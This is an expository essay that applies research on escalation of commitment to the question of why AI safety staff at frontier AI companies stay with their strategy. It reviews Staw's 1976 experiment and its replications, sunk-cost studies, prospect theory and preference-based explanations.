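# Escalation of commitment among AI safety staff: why people keep backing a strategy they chose

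## What escalation of commitment is and why it is raised about AI safety staff

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to continue or increase an investment in a chosen course of action after negative feedback, beyond what the evidence warrants. Negative feedback is evidence that the course of action is not producing the intended results. The organizational psychologist Barry Staw began the experimental study of it in 1976. Researchers in psychology, management and economics have since used escalation of commitment to explain why firms stay with failing ventures, couples stay in deteriorating relationships and the United States stayed in Vietnam.

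A similar question arises about some AI safety staff who took jobs at the companies that build the most capable AI systems because they expected to influence what those companies do. If evidence then arrives that their influence is small and they stay anyway, they may be escalating their commitment. They may also have good reasons for staying, and it is hard to tell the difference from the outside.

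### The parts of an escalation situation

In *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action*, Brockner (1992) reviewed about the first fifteen years of this research and listed what escalation situations have in common. A person has already put resources into reaching a goal, such as money, time or even their sense of who they are. They then get negative feedback, which shows at least that they have not reached the goal yet. They do not know whether putting in more would be enough, and they can choose to continue or stop, usually more than once.

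The choice is a dilemma because the person doesn't know whether the next payment will succeed. If they knew it would, they could make it without hesitation, and if they knew it would fail, they would have little reason to make it.

One of Brockner's examples is a person who waits a very long time for a bus to a place within easy walking distance. The time spent waiting is the investment, and the bus's failure to arrive is the negative feedback. The person doesn't know when the bus will come and could start walking at any moment.

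Organizations get into the same position with far more at stake. The Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island, New York, was originally expected to cost $65 million. According to the Long Island Power Authority, the area's public utility, construction continued through cost overruns, repeated delays and widespread public opposition, and the plant ended up costing nearly $5.5 billion, more than eighty times the estimate. It reached the testing stage but never generated power.

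Those figures do not prove escalation. A half-built plant can be worth finishing if the remaining cost is lower than what the plant will earn, however badly the original budget failed. To show escalation, one would have to know what the builders could reasonably have expected each time they decided to carry on. *Escalation of Commitment*, an overview of the research, also says that putting more into a failing investment is often the best choice. It applies the term only when objective evidence indicates that continuing is unwise and the person continues anyway.

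### Sunk costs, responsibility and persistence

People often use "sunk cost" and "escalation" as if they were the same thing. A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. The sunk cost effect, as Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, define it, is a greater tendency to continue an endeavor once one has made such an investment. It does not require any bad news. In their field experiment, a ticket seller at Ohio University's theater gave randomly chosen buyers of season tickets a discount. Over the first half of the season the buyers who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets each on average, against about 3.3 for those who had paid less. Nothing about the plays was failing, so these people showed a sunk cost effect without escalating anything. (It was a small experiment, with 54 buyers in the final sample, and the difference had gone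 by the second half of the season.)

The responsibility effect, which Staw reported in a 1976 experiment, is the finding that people who made the first decision put more into a failing course than people who inherited it. It is distinct from the sunk cost effect, in which people continue because of how much has already been spent. Questionnaires by Arkes and Blumer suggest that sunk costs can influence even people who had no part in the original decision. Students read that they were the president of an airline that had spent most of a $10 million research budget on a plane invisible to radar, and that a rival had just begun selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last tenth of the money to finish. Other students read the same story about a company called Acme, in which they had no role, and 37 of 58 advised Acme to finish. When the story said Acme had not started the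 plane, only 2 of 37 favored building it.

Most of the effect remained among people who had no part in the original decision, and that part is due to sunk cost. The fall from 85% to 64% is in the direction we would expect if responsibility also mattered. But reading "you are the president" is a weak substitute for having made a decision, and a similar comparison using ski trips found no difference. Arkes and Blumer called their own support for the role of personal involvement equivocal.

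Persistence is a neutral word for carrying on. Warranted persistence is continuing after negative feedback because the expected future results are still better than those of the alternatives. The person waiting at the bus stop, for example, may be behaving sensibly. Arkes and Blumer discuss an argument from an earlier analysis of such experiments that patience has a rational basis, because continued waiting makes the bus more likely to come. The person should compare the remaining wait with the walk, and consider the time already spent waiting only as evidence about whether the bus is running.

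One difficulty is that the person making the comparison also makes the forecast. In another version of the airline study, students who had already spent the money put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 among students who had spent nothing. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or resulted from the decision to continue. Either way, a sincere belief that a plan will succeed does not show that continuing is justified.

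### The influence premise

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety staff are employees of these companies who work on reducing the risks of the models, or who joined mainly for that purpose. Many of them could do related work at a university, a nonprofit or a government institute. The main argument for joining a company instead is the influence premise, the claim that working at a frontier AI company gives safety-minded people real influence over how AI is developed.

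Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's side of the argument. It says that some of the most serious problems may only show up in systems near human level, so researchers without such systems cannot study them. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a set of written principles, only work on large models. And if future models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will have to come from large models. The document adds that, besides doing research, an organization needs to know how to put new safety research into real systems quickly. *The Checklist*, a planning essay written from inside the company, also ties the ability to do safety work there "in large part" to access to frontier technology.

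Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, argued for working at an AI company in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded that July by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He thinks that for many people a job at a company like Anthropic will be the best way to steer the technology well, because there are ways of reducing risk "that you can only do if you're a competitive frontier AI company." Such a company can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy, and it can attract recruits by being responsible, which puts pressure on competitors to improve. It can also try out policies that regulators might later make compulsory, and tell the world what powerful models can do.

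Put together, the premise is a chain with three links:

1. A company whose leaders take the risks seriously stays at the frontier.
2. Its safety staff shape what the company decides.
3. The company's conduct shapes what rivals and regulators do.

If the company changes its own behavior and nobody else follows, its safety staff have still made one developer's models safer. That has some value, but less than the premise implies. Karnofsky says in the 80,000 Hours interview that he sees no way to reduce the risk to a low level without government policy playing an important role, so much depends on the link to regulators.

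A company at the frontier gains influence, but it also helps to push the frontier forward. Anthropic calls this a difficult trade-off and warns against safety-motivated research that speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology. Karnofsky argues that the effect is small, because so many developers want to race whatever anyone else does that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies. He would like it to slow, other things being equal, but he thinks a general withdrawal would do harm on balance. 80,000 Hours notes that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. The stake does not refute his argument, but it makes his confidence in it weaker evidence than the same confidence from someone with nothing to gain.

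The link between safety staff and company decisions gets the least argument of the three, although a person weighing a job offer needs it most. In *Core views*, Anthropic writes that concern about safety drives its choices on governance, hiring and deployment, but it does not explain how an employee who thought a decision wrong could get it changed. The independent researcher Andy Matuschak found the document unpersuasive for related reasons in *Anthropic*, his notes on it. He says it does not discuss the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom he expects to face strong pressure to accelerate, or explain why other labs would pay attention to the safety work that Anthropic publishes. These gaps in the argument do not show how much influence safety staff have actually had.

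### From investments to careers

No published study appears to have measured escalation among safety staff, so applying the research to them means inferring from other people in other situations. Still, the parts of those situations roughly match the parts of theirs. The right-hand column below describes a hypothetical researcher who took the job because of the influence premise.

| Part of the situation | A construction project | A safety researcher's career |
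|---|---|---|
| Initial choice | Approving the plant | Joining a frontier AI company to gain influence |
| Investment | Money and building time | Years of work, specialized skills, reputation, having defended the choice to friends |
| Negative feedback | Overruns and delays | Managers overrule safety advice; rivals ignore the company's example |
| Uncertainty | Whether the plant will ever open | Whether seniority, or the next model, will bring more influence |
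| Option to stop | Abandoning the site | Resigning, or moving to a regulator, a university or an outside evaluator |

Research on sunk costs has long included jobs. Arkes and Blumer give the example of someone who wonders whether to stay in a terrible job after spending a year training for it, and an EBSCO encyclopedia entry lists job situations alongside business ventures and personal relationships. Brockner includes self-identity among the resources people can invest, and this may matter most for safety staff. Someone who has told family, colleagues and perhaps the public that joining was right has invested more than time in the decision. Two motives could then keep that person in the job. Self-justification is defending a past choice to keep seeing oneself as competent and reasonable, and external justification is defending it to look competent or consistent to others.

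Unvested equity is company shares that an employee forfeits by leaving before a set date. Because the employee can still gain or lose these shares, they are a future consequence of staying, not a sunk cost, although they look like one. Someone who stays for the money may deserve criticism on other grounds, but is responding to an incentive and need not be escalating commitment.

The concept of escalation fits safety researchers least well when it comes to what they get from continuing. Someone allocating a budget has one purpose and must spend more money to continue, whereas a safety researcher who stays is paid and also gets colleagues, interesting problems and access to large models. Staying may give the researcher a good life even if it is a poor way to influence the company. It may also be a good way to reduce risk, if the researcher joined for access to the models and never counted on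 changing the company's decisions. An ignored memo would annoy that researcher but would hardly be negative feedback on the original choice.

Careers also continue by default. A manager with a failing project has to approve the next payment, which leaves a dated decision that others can examine, while an employee only has to keep coming to work. Drummond and Chell (2001), in *Life's chances and choices*, call this entrapment, meaning that people become locked into a decision through the passage of time rather than by actively reinvesting in something that is failing. They compared the careers of two solicitors, one successful and one not, and found some support for the idea that commitments people pick up along the way in a job keep them there. They were more struck by how far rationalizing events afterwards helped to sustain persistence. Two cases cannot show how common this is, but they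 suggest that a safety researcher might drift for years without ever making the kind of decision that the experiments measure. The researcher would then have to notice that there is a decision to make before de-escalating, which means reducing or ending investment in a failing course.

The responsibility effect is also hard to apply to AI safety staff. Experimenters find it by comparing people who chose a course of action with people who inherited one, but AI safety staff all chose their jobs. Employees are responsible for having joined, while founders are responsible for the strategy of building frontier models in order to make them safer, so the two groups could respond quite differently to the same bad news.

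Safety staff also get less clear feedback than Shoreham's builders, who could track costs and delays. When a company rejects a safety researcher's advice, the advice may have been wrong, the company may have listened and found a stronger reason on the other side, or the researcher may have no influence. Measuring that influence would require knowing what the company would have done without its safety staff, which nobody observes. Evidence about the larger gamble is also hard to interpret. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, and that signs of being in a bad one "may be sudden and hard to spot." After reading the same rejected memo, one colleague could conclude that it is time to leave and another that the next memo needs to be better, and neither would be making an obvious mistake.

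## Staw's experiment on personal responsibility and its replications

The responsibility effect goes back to one role-playing exercise, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), in which 240 business school students divided money between the two divisions of a struggling company. Students gave the most to a failing division when they had picked it themselves. If this holds generally, it is a reason to be wary of how safety staff judge an employer they chose. Some researchers who reran the exercise got Staw's result and others did not, and the closest recent replications have at best partly matched it.

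### The two-division company

Each student read a case about a fictitious company whose earnings had been falling for ten years. Its two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products, had both recently begun making a small loss. The directors had found an extra $10 million for research and development, and all of it had to go to one division. About half of the students chose the division themselves, while the rest learned that another financial officer had already chosen it.

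The case then moved forward five years. Students saw new sales and earnings figures, and Staw gave them one of two versions. In the good-results version, the division that had received the money had returned to profit while the other had declined further. In the bad-results version, the two divisions' results were swapped. Students then chose how to split $20 million between the divisions. Staw measured their commitment by how much they gave to the division that had received the first $10 million.

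Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) reprinted the accounts with newer dates in *Escalation Bias*. The accounts are less one-sided than that description suggests. The division that recovered lost a little money in two of the five years and finished with earnings of $1.28 million on sales of $910 million. The one that declined finished with a loss of $4.16 million, but its sales were still rising slowly. A student could fund the improving division or decide that the weaker one needed the money more, and nothing in the case would prove either choice wrong.

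This is why Staw needed the students who had not made the first choice. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, explain that researchers usually can't define the correct amount to reinvest, so they use people without responsibility as a more or less impartial comparison. The comparison also controls for sunk costs, because the company had already spent the same $10 million in every version, which should have influenced both groups equally.

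### What Staw found

Armstrong and colleagues give the averages for the 119 students who made the first choice. After bad results, these students put 64.8% of the $20 million, or about $13.0 million, back into the division they had chosen, compared with 46.0%, or about $9.2 million, after good results.

Students who had inherited the first choice showed less of this pattern. In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) estimated the original effects at *d* = 0.49 for responsibility and *d* = 0.55 for results. The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Both effects were about half a standard deviation, which is substantial for a role-play exercise only a few paragraphs long.

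Two claims are mixed together here, and later researchers have often tested only one of them. The first is that people put more into a choice after bad results than after good ones, which Armstrong and colleagues call escalation bias. The second is the responsibility effect, that people put more into a choice they made themselves. Staw explained the effect as self-justification. A student who inherited a failing division has nothing to justify, and neither does a student whose own choice succeeded, so only students whose own choice turned out badly should put in more. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of responsibility depends on the results.

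Even a perfect replication could not show that the responsible students decided badly, since, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, they had too little information to make an economically sound decision. Staw's comparison is still useful, because if two groups read the same accounts and allocate different amounts, at least one group is responding to something other than the accounts.

### Early limits

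The first doubts were about how long the effect lasts. In a 1977 study, Staw and Frederick Fox had people make three investments in a row and found that the effect was not stable over time. Armstrong and colleagues cite Bruce McCain's 1986 study among those in which people escalated at first but stopped as the negative feedback continued. One reason they suggest for the early escalation is that people may think the investment hasn't had time to work or that the first sum was too small. Either belief can be reasonable, but repeated bad results make both harder to hold.

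That limit matters a good deal for safety staff, because Staw's students reacted to one bad report in a single session, while a researcher who has been at a company for four years has seen the outcomes of many decisions. Based on McCain's pattern, we would expect such a researcher to keep backing a strategy for a while and then leave.

Other researchers could not find the initial escalation either. Singer and Singer (1986) reran only the condition in which Staw had found the most escalation, where participants were responsible for the first choice and the results were bad. Some participants cut the funds of the division they had chosen, and the others split the money about evenly. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the 96 participants put an average of 46% of the money back into that division, compared with 64.8% in Staw's experiment. The replication showed that the case does not reliably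 produce Staw's highest figure, but it could not test the effect of responsibility because it had no group without it.

Armstrong's team got the original materials from Staw and changed the subject from research and development to marketing. They expected to find escalation. Across four experiments with 365 business students, they made seven comparisons between people who got bad results and people who got good ones. They also varied whether the new accounts covered five years or five quarters, in case people thought too little time had passed to judge. The table gives the share of the $20 million that people put back into their own first choice, with Staw's figures at the top.

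| Decision | Accounts | People | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (Staw) | Annual | 119 | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, experiment 1 | Annual | 79 | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, experiment 2 | Annual | 26 | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, experiment 2 | Quarterly | 28 | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, experiment 3 | Annual | 56 | 49.8% | 50.4% |
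| Advertising, experiment 3 | Quarterly | 49 | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Product design, experiment 4 | Annual | 59 | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, experiment 4 | Quarterly | 68 | 47.5% | 56.3% |

Only two of the seven comparisons go in the same direction as Staw's result, and neither difference is statistically significant. The unweighted averages are 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. Some of the groups are tiny, but the average difference of minus one percentage point is far from Staw's gap of nearly nineteen.

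Looking for a reason, the team found that students who took part in class behaved like volunteers, MBA students behaved like undergraduates, and business experience made no difference. Research and development often pays off late, which could justify ignoring early losses, but product design should also pay off late, and it showed no escalation. Participants gave fairly sensible explanations. They wanted to spread their risk while they were unsure and avoid changing course abruptly until they knew more. In the first experiment, only three of the 38 people with bad results said they were not ready to give up on the division yet.

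Everyone in these experiments had made the first choice, because Armstrong's team took the effect of responsibility as given. Their results therefore count against escalation bias but don't test the effect of responsibility. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, supports Staw more. It reports that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation, but that people can escalate without either. This departs from Staw's account, in which both had to be present.

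### The Polish replication

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested both claims. They translated Staw's case into Polish and recruited 425 people through social media, word of mouth and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They kept 365 of them in the sample. Participants divided the $20 million with a slider. They also took short tests of numerical ability and reflective thinking, and neither score predicted escalation.

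People gave more to the originally funded division when it had done well (F(1, 357) = 5.69, p = .018), but whether they had chosen the division themselves made no detectable difference (F = 0.05, p = .828). The interaction between performance and choice, the most important test of Staw's explanation, was also close to zero (F(1, 357) = 0.15, p = .704). If responsibility had no influence on how people react to bad results, a study like this would produce an interaction at least that large about 70% of the time.

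Białek and colleagues describe the effect of performance as consistent with Staw's finding. That looks like a mistake, since Staw's responsible students gave more to the division that had failed. The Polish result contradicts his finding on this point as well.

The null result is unlikely to be due to a small sample. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the overall responsibility gap at about 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.2. Staw's gap of 0.49 is far outside that range. If the effect is real and the study was large enough, something about the procedure must have weakened it, and there are two plausible candidates.

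The first difference is that Staw's responsible students had to explain their first choice briefly in writing before they saw the results, and Białek's team dropped this step. They argued that the hypothesis concerns responsibility, not explanation, and that working out reasons also helps people remember the material. They have a point, because Staw's responsible students had both made a choice and argued for it, so he could not tell which produced the effect.

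But dropping the explanation may have removed most of the participants' sense of responsibility. Choosing between two imaginary divisions with nearly identical accounts takes a few seconds, and a participant has little reason to feel that the choice was theirs. Someone who has written down why Consumer Products deserves the money has to contradict their own words to change their mind, and they probably remember the arguments for it better than the arguments against.

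If the effect occurs only in people who have argued for their choice, Staw's finding is narrower than people usually assume. It would still apply to many safety staff, since they have defended their choice to others.

Some evidence suggests that the missing explanation doesn't account for everything. Armstrong's participants explained their first choice in writing and put identifying numbers on their papers, yet they gave no more to failing divisions than to successful ones. Armstrong's team did not measure the responsibility effect, so the missing explanation could still matter there.

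The second possible explanation is inattention. Participants had to keep track of who made the first choice, which division got the money and which one recovered. Anyone who lost track of who made the first choice was not really in either responsibility group, and including such people brings the two groups' averages closer together. Białek's team did not check whether participants understood the case or paid attention. They tried to compensate by removing anyone who finished the whole survey in under 200 seconds or took more than 3,000. The 200-second minimum was lenient, since participants had to read a business case, study two sets of accounts and attempt seven mathematical problems. Armstrong's students typically spent about fifteen minutes on the case alone.

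The team defends its data by noting that only 40 people split the money evenly, as a bored participant might, and that removing them changed almost nothing. Scores on the two tests were also similar to those in earlier research. These results make it unlikely that people were clicking at random. But participants may not have remembered whose decision they were dealing with, because someone can work carefully on a bat-and-ball puzzle after skimming the story that came before it.

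Białek and colleagues also consider whether their participants treated another person's decision as their own, which would have made both groups escalate and left no difference between them to detect. They reject the idea because participants gave more to successful divisions than to failing ones. This argument is weaker than they suggest, since people could feel some loyalty to an inherited choice and still respond to results. Most outsiders in Arkes and Blumer's airline questionnaire also favored finishing. Still, anyone who defends Staw's claim about escalation by saying that everyone escalates equally has to give up his claim about responsibility.

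### The 2025 replication

Dhanda and colleagues ran the closest replication so far. They registered their plan in advance, used what they describe as identical procedures and materials, and recruited 403 people in November 2018 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They analyzed the answers of 400, whose average age was 39. Based on Staw's effect sizes, an estimated 219 would have been enough. The team found partial support for Staw. The table gives the average amount, in millions of dollars out of 20, that people put into the originally funded division.

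| | Made the first choice | Inherited the first choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After good results | 11.49 | 9.02 | 2.47 |
| After bad results | 8.41 | 6.99 | 1.42 |

People who had made the first choice invested more in it than people who had inherited it, as Staw would predict, but the difference was larger after good results than after bad ones. People responsible for a choice that had turned out badly invested less in it than either group with good results, although Staw's theory predicts that they would invest the most. On average, they gave it about 42% of the money, compared with about 65% among Staw's students, and gave the rest to the division they had originally turned down.

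The gap relevant to the responsibility effect is the $1.42 million after bad results, a little under 0.3 standard deviations. The spread of the answers implies a standard error of about $0.7 million, or about half the gap. The gap also varied with the division first funded. Among people whose company had first funded Industrial Products, those who had made the choice gave $2.38 million more than those who had inherited it. For Consumer Products, the difference was $0.12 million. These groups are small and the contrast may be chance, but $1.42 million is still not a precise estimate.

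People's initial preferences could explain both rows of the table more simply than self-justification does. People who choose a division presumably see merit in it, and may still see some of that merit five years later. People who inherit a choice would often have picked the other division. Choosers would then give more to their division whether the news was good or bad, without feeling any need to defend themselves. Schultze and colleagues also note that responsibility can affect reinvestment through people's preferences.

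The same difficulty arises with safety staff. A researcher who joined a frontier AI company probably found the influence premise more convincing than one who turned the job down. If the one who joined gives less weight to a piece of bad news, that may only reflect what each of them already believed.

In the same paper, Dhanda and colleagues also tried to replicate a 2007 experiment in which personal responsibility and the possibility of regret had increased escalation. They found neither effect. They had changed some of the materials, so this replication is looser than their replication of Staw's experiment.

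The Polish participants may have paid less attention than the 2025 participants. Good results raised the average allocation by about half a standard deviation in the 2025 sample but only about a quarter in the Polish one. We would expect this gap if more of the Polish participants had lost track of the story, though the samples also differed in age, country and language. Carelessness on that scale could have hidden a small responsibility effect, but probably not one as large as Staw reported.

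### What remains of the original claim

The number of failed replications depends on what one counts. FORRT's record for *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, in an online atlas of replications, lists one failure, by Białek's team, and one mixed result, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022. It does not list the 2025 study. Besides these direct replications, many experiments vary the task, and a fair number of them support Staw's finding. Białek and colleagues cite a 1994 study that found escalation in simulated managerial decisions and a 2017 study that found it among German but not Chinese participants. Schultze and colleagues say that responsible people usually reinvest more, and their own experiments found a responsibility effect that came partly from how people evaluated new information.

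Real money may also make a difference. Participants in Staw's experiment and in the Polish and American replications lost nothing when their division failed. Martens and Orzen (2021) used real payoffs and found that responsibility mattered when bad news came with a loss. If that result holds up, experiments with hypothetical budgets may understate the effect of responsibility. Safety staff would be closer to Martens and Orzen's participants, since a mistaken career choice harms the person who made it.

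The strong version of Staw's claim, that people invest more after their own choice fails than after it succeeds, is now hard to defend. Neither recent replication found that pattern, and Armstrong's team did not find it in marketing decisions. A weaker version, that people who made a choice tend to favor it more than people who inherited it, has better support, but the size of the tendency is uncertain and it may have little to do with failure.

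Under the weaker version, safety staff who chose to join a frontier AI company should on average back that choice somewhat more than colleagues who came to it some other way, for instance because the company bought their employer. They should also do so when things are going well, so their optimism after a setback isn't evidence that the setback made them defensive. The tendency is small enough that knowing a researcher chose the job gives us very little information about whether they are staying for bad reasons. In the 2025 study, responsibility shifted the average allocation after bad results by seven percentage points of the budget, while individual answers had a standard deviation of about 25 points.

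## Why people responsible for a choice keep backing it

People may favor their own earlier choice because they want to keep thinking well of their judgment, are gambling to escape a loss, liked the option better from the start, or expect others to think less of them for changing course. Only some of these reasons make the extra investment a mistake. A manager who continues because quitting would keep her from getting her next job may be acting in her own interest but against her employer's. One person can also have several of these reasons at once, so the most useful experiments are those in which the explanations predict different behavior.

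### Self-justification

Staw's explanation builds on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. Festinger argued that people feel uncomfortable when two of their beliefs clash, and relieve the discomfort by changing whichever belief is easier to change. Suppose a manager believes she makes good decisions and then learns that the division she chose to fund is losing money. She can't undo the choice and doesn't want to conclude that her judgment is poor, so she finds it easier to believe that the losses are temporary. Investing more fits that belief, and a recovery would prove her right.

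Brockner describes the motive as an unwillingness to admit that earlier spending was in vain. Staw pointed out that the process can reinforce itself, because if the extra investment also fails, the manager has a larger loss to justify.

In 1986 Joel Brockner and several colleagues tested self-justification by varying how much failure reflected on the person. People in their experiments put resources into a task and kept getting bad results. They persisted more when the results seemed to reflect on an important part of their identity. This supports self-justification, because learning that a task measures something important about you doesn't improve the odds that investing more will succeed. But people may also care more about succeeding at such a task, which would make more attempts worthwhile.

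Dissonance theory does not predict what a person under this kind of threat will do next, because continuing is only one way to relieve the discomfort. A safety researcher who finds that she has little influence could decide that she was right to join but that the company has since changed. This protects her self-image just as well and lets her resign. Self-justification could therefore produce both loyal employees and angry former ones. The 2025 replication of Staw's experiment challenges this explanation more directly, because people whose own choice had failed, and who therefore had the most to justify, invested less than people whose choice had succeeded.

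One way to test whether people keep investing to justify their earlier choice is to give them a good excuse for their losses. If an unforeseeable accident caused the losses, a manager has little to justify, because her judgment is not in question. The case for continuing may even be better, because the accident is unlikely to happen again. She would therefore invest less than a manager without an excuse if she were trying to justify herself, but at least as much if she cared only about future profits.

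### Escaping a loss

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, offers an explanation that does not depend on self-image. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and each further dollar of loss hurts a little less than the one before. People who are already behind will therefore take risks they would otherwise refuse.

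Whyte (1993), in *Escalating Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, gave individuals and groups six scenarios in which a company had already put substantial funds into a losing course of action. Investing more would probably make things worse but might reverse the losses. Stopping would make the loss certain, so a person who thinks in terms of losses may prefer to gamble on investing more.

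A standard formula for how bad a loss feels, with estimates that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, is

v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88

where x is a negative number, the amount lost. Suppose stopping a project means losing 10 for certain, while continuing means an even chance of losing 21 or losing nothing. The two options score as follows:

- Stop: −2.25 × 10^0.88 ≈ −17.1
- Continue: ½ × (−2.25 × 21^0.88) ≈ −16.4

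Continuing has the less painful score, so the person continues, although the average loss is 10.5 instead of 10. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this example leaves out.)

A successor who takes over the project may regard the 10 as already gone and count gains and losses from the present. Stopping then brings no gain or loss, while continuing brings an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 11. In the theory, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88, without the multiplier of 2.25 that applies to losses.

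| Starting point | Stop | Continue | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first investment | Lose 10 (−17.1) | Even chance of losing 21 or nothing (−16.4) | Continue |
| The present | No change (0) | Even chance of losing 11 or gaining 10 (−5.5) | Stop |

As Schultze and colleagues explain the theory, the responsibility effect arises because people who made the first decision see bad results as losses, while people who had no part in it do not. Both groups face the same amounts of money and the same odds.

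The formula explains persistence only when the average loss from taking the risk is fairly close to the certain loss. With an even chance of full recovery, the person in the example would risk losing up to about 22, which is 11 on average, or 10% more than the certain loss. With a one in ten chance of recovery, they would risk losing no more than about 11.3, for an average loss less than 2% above the certain one. Prospect theory's other claim, that people give small chances too much weight, would raise these limits. Without it, the formula can't explain why someone would put more money into a nearly hopeless project.

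*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) tested loss framing with real money, in a simplified poker game against a computer. Players saw both sides' cards and three of the five shared cards. They could pay to reveal the fourth card, then pay again to reveal the fifth. In one experiment, half of the 80 players started with nothing and could gain up to 27,000 points, and the other half started with 27,000 and could lose them. The payouts were identical in both versions. Players in the loss version were more likely to pay for the fifth card, although the evidence was modest (p = .039).

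Framing mattered mostly when the computer had placed the first bet. When players had placed it themselves, they paid for the last card about as often under either framing. This roughly fits the idea that people who make a choice already think of its failure as a loss, without prompting. But if that were the whole explanation, describing the game as losses should have made players treat the computer's bets like their own, and the difference only narrowed. The researchers suggest another reason why framing had little effect on players' own bets. Players were already betting so often on hands they had chosen that the loss frame had little room to raise the rate.

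Earlier results are just as mixed. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* describes a 1995 experiment in which groups of three showed a larger responsibility effect when the researcher described the outcomes as losses. In a 1994 study, framing mattered only when people had little information about the context. Safety staff usually know a lot about their situation, so a change of wording may not sway them much. *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions* (Morgan and Hansen, 2006) compared prospect theory with self-justification after removing differences in framing between conditions, and found that prospect theory predicted escalation better in that setting.

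If a manager continues a project only to escape a loss, she should be just as willing to move the remaining money into another risky project with the same odds of winning everything back. Prospect theory doesn't explain why she would prefer the original project, but self-justification does, because only that project's success would show that she chose well.

A safety researcher who feels they have gained too little influence in four years could stay and hope for promotion, or quit and start an organization that will probably fail. Quitting may be the bigger gamble, so loss framing could push the researcher to leave.

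### Prior preference and biased evaluation

Initial preferences could explain the results of the 2025 replication. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey argue in *Preference-based escalation* (2009) that these preferences account for the whole responsibility effect. Suppose, for example, that people who prefer a division give it $12 million after bad results, and people who prefer its rival give it $8 million. If everyone who chose the division prefers it, they give it $12 million on average. If the people who inherited the choice are evenly split, they give it $10 million on average. The researcher would report a $2 million responsibility effect, even though being responsible had changed nobody's decision.

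Schulz-Hardt's team ran two experiments, one on hypothetical investments and one on whether people stuck with a strategy for a task. People who had made the initial choice preferred the chosen option more strongly than people who had not. Once the team accounted for preference, responsibility had no further effect. People who inherited an option they liked reinvested about as much as people who had chosen it, and persisted about as long.

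The poker experiments challenge that conclusion. In the second experiment, 49 players first looked at 150 opening hands and said whether they would bet on each. They later played these hands for money. Sometimes they placed the first bet themselves, and sometimes one of two computer advisors did it for them. One advisor, "Random," bet half the time regardless of the cards, and the other, "Maximize," bet only when the odds were favorable. Players knew how each advisor worked.

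Players were more likely to pay for the last card when they had liked the hand beforehand, as Schulz-Hardt's team would predict. But they were also more likely to pay when they had placed the first bet themselves, even compared with hands that "Maximize" had backed. This held after the researchers accounted for preference and the chance of losing. They concluded that preference and responsibility each increase escalation.

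However, a yes-or-no question does not distinguish a hand that a player barely liked from one they were eager to bet on. Players probably put real money on the hands they liked most, so part of the apparent responsibility effect could still be due to preference.

Unlike Staw's case, these experiments had a correct answer. Paying for the last card was worthwhile whenever the chance of losing was below two thirds. Players paid too often for bad hands they had backed themselves, and they gave up too often on good hands that the computer had backed. Responsibility helped when the odds were good and did harm when they were bad, so whether a tendency to stick with one's own choices is harmful overall depends on how often those choices are worth continuing.

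Preference can also influence how people read new evidence. Schultze and colleagues found that researchers' earlier belief that people responsible for a failing choice look for information supporting it came mostly from a single 1987 study with only 12 people in each group. In that study, people responsible for a failure tended to ask for information about the past, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of self-justification. But the most popular item was about the reasons for earlier successes and failures, which anyone deciding whether to continue would want to read.

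Schultze's team looked for the bias in three experiments and did not find it. In one, students could read up to six of twelve expert reports, and half of the twelve recommended reinvesting. The team tried to make the students responsible for the original choice defensive by telling them that a conference presentation would show their photograph and describe their decisions. The students still divided their reading almost evenly between the two sides.

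Responsible students did judge what they read differently. In the next experiment, 164 students chose four reports to read and rated each one's credibility, relevance and author's expertise from 0 to 10. Schultze's team compared these ratings with those of a separate group who had no investment to make. Responsible students' ratings leaned toward reinvestment by an average of 0.40 points, while the ratings of students who weren't responsible barely leaned either way. Responsible students then put €11.48 million of the €20 million available into the failing division, compared with €8.66 million for those who weren't responsible. The difference in ratings accounted for about a third of the effect of responsibility on reinvestment.

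In a fourth experiment, researchers gave 204 students reports, some of them deliberately weak. One weak report argued for reinvestment partly by discussing the Mongolian and Tibetan markets. Students responsible for the original choice again rated the reports as more favorable to reinvestment than other students did, and invested more. But this time their ratings were close to neutral, while the other students' ratings leaned toward withdrawal. Schultze and colleagues suggest that their benchmark for a neutral rating was slightly off, and that correcting it would bring the results into line with the earlier experiment. That is plausible, but it is safer to conclude only that the two groups differed, because it is less clear which of them was biased.

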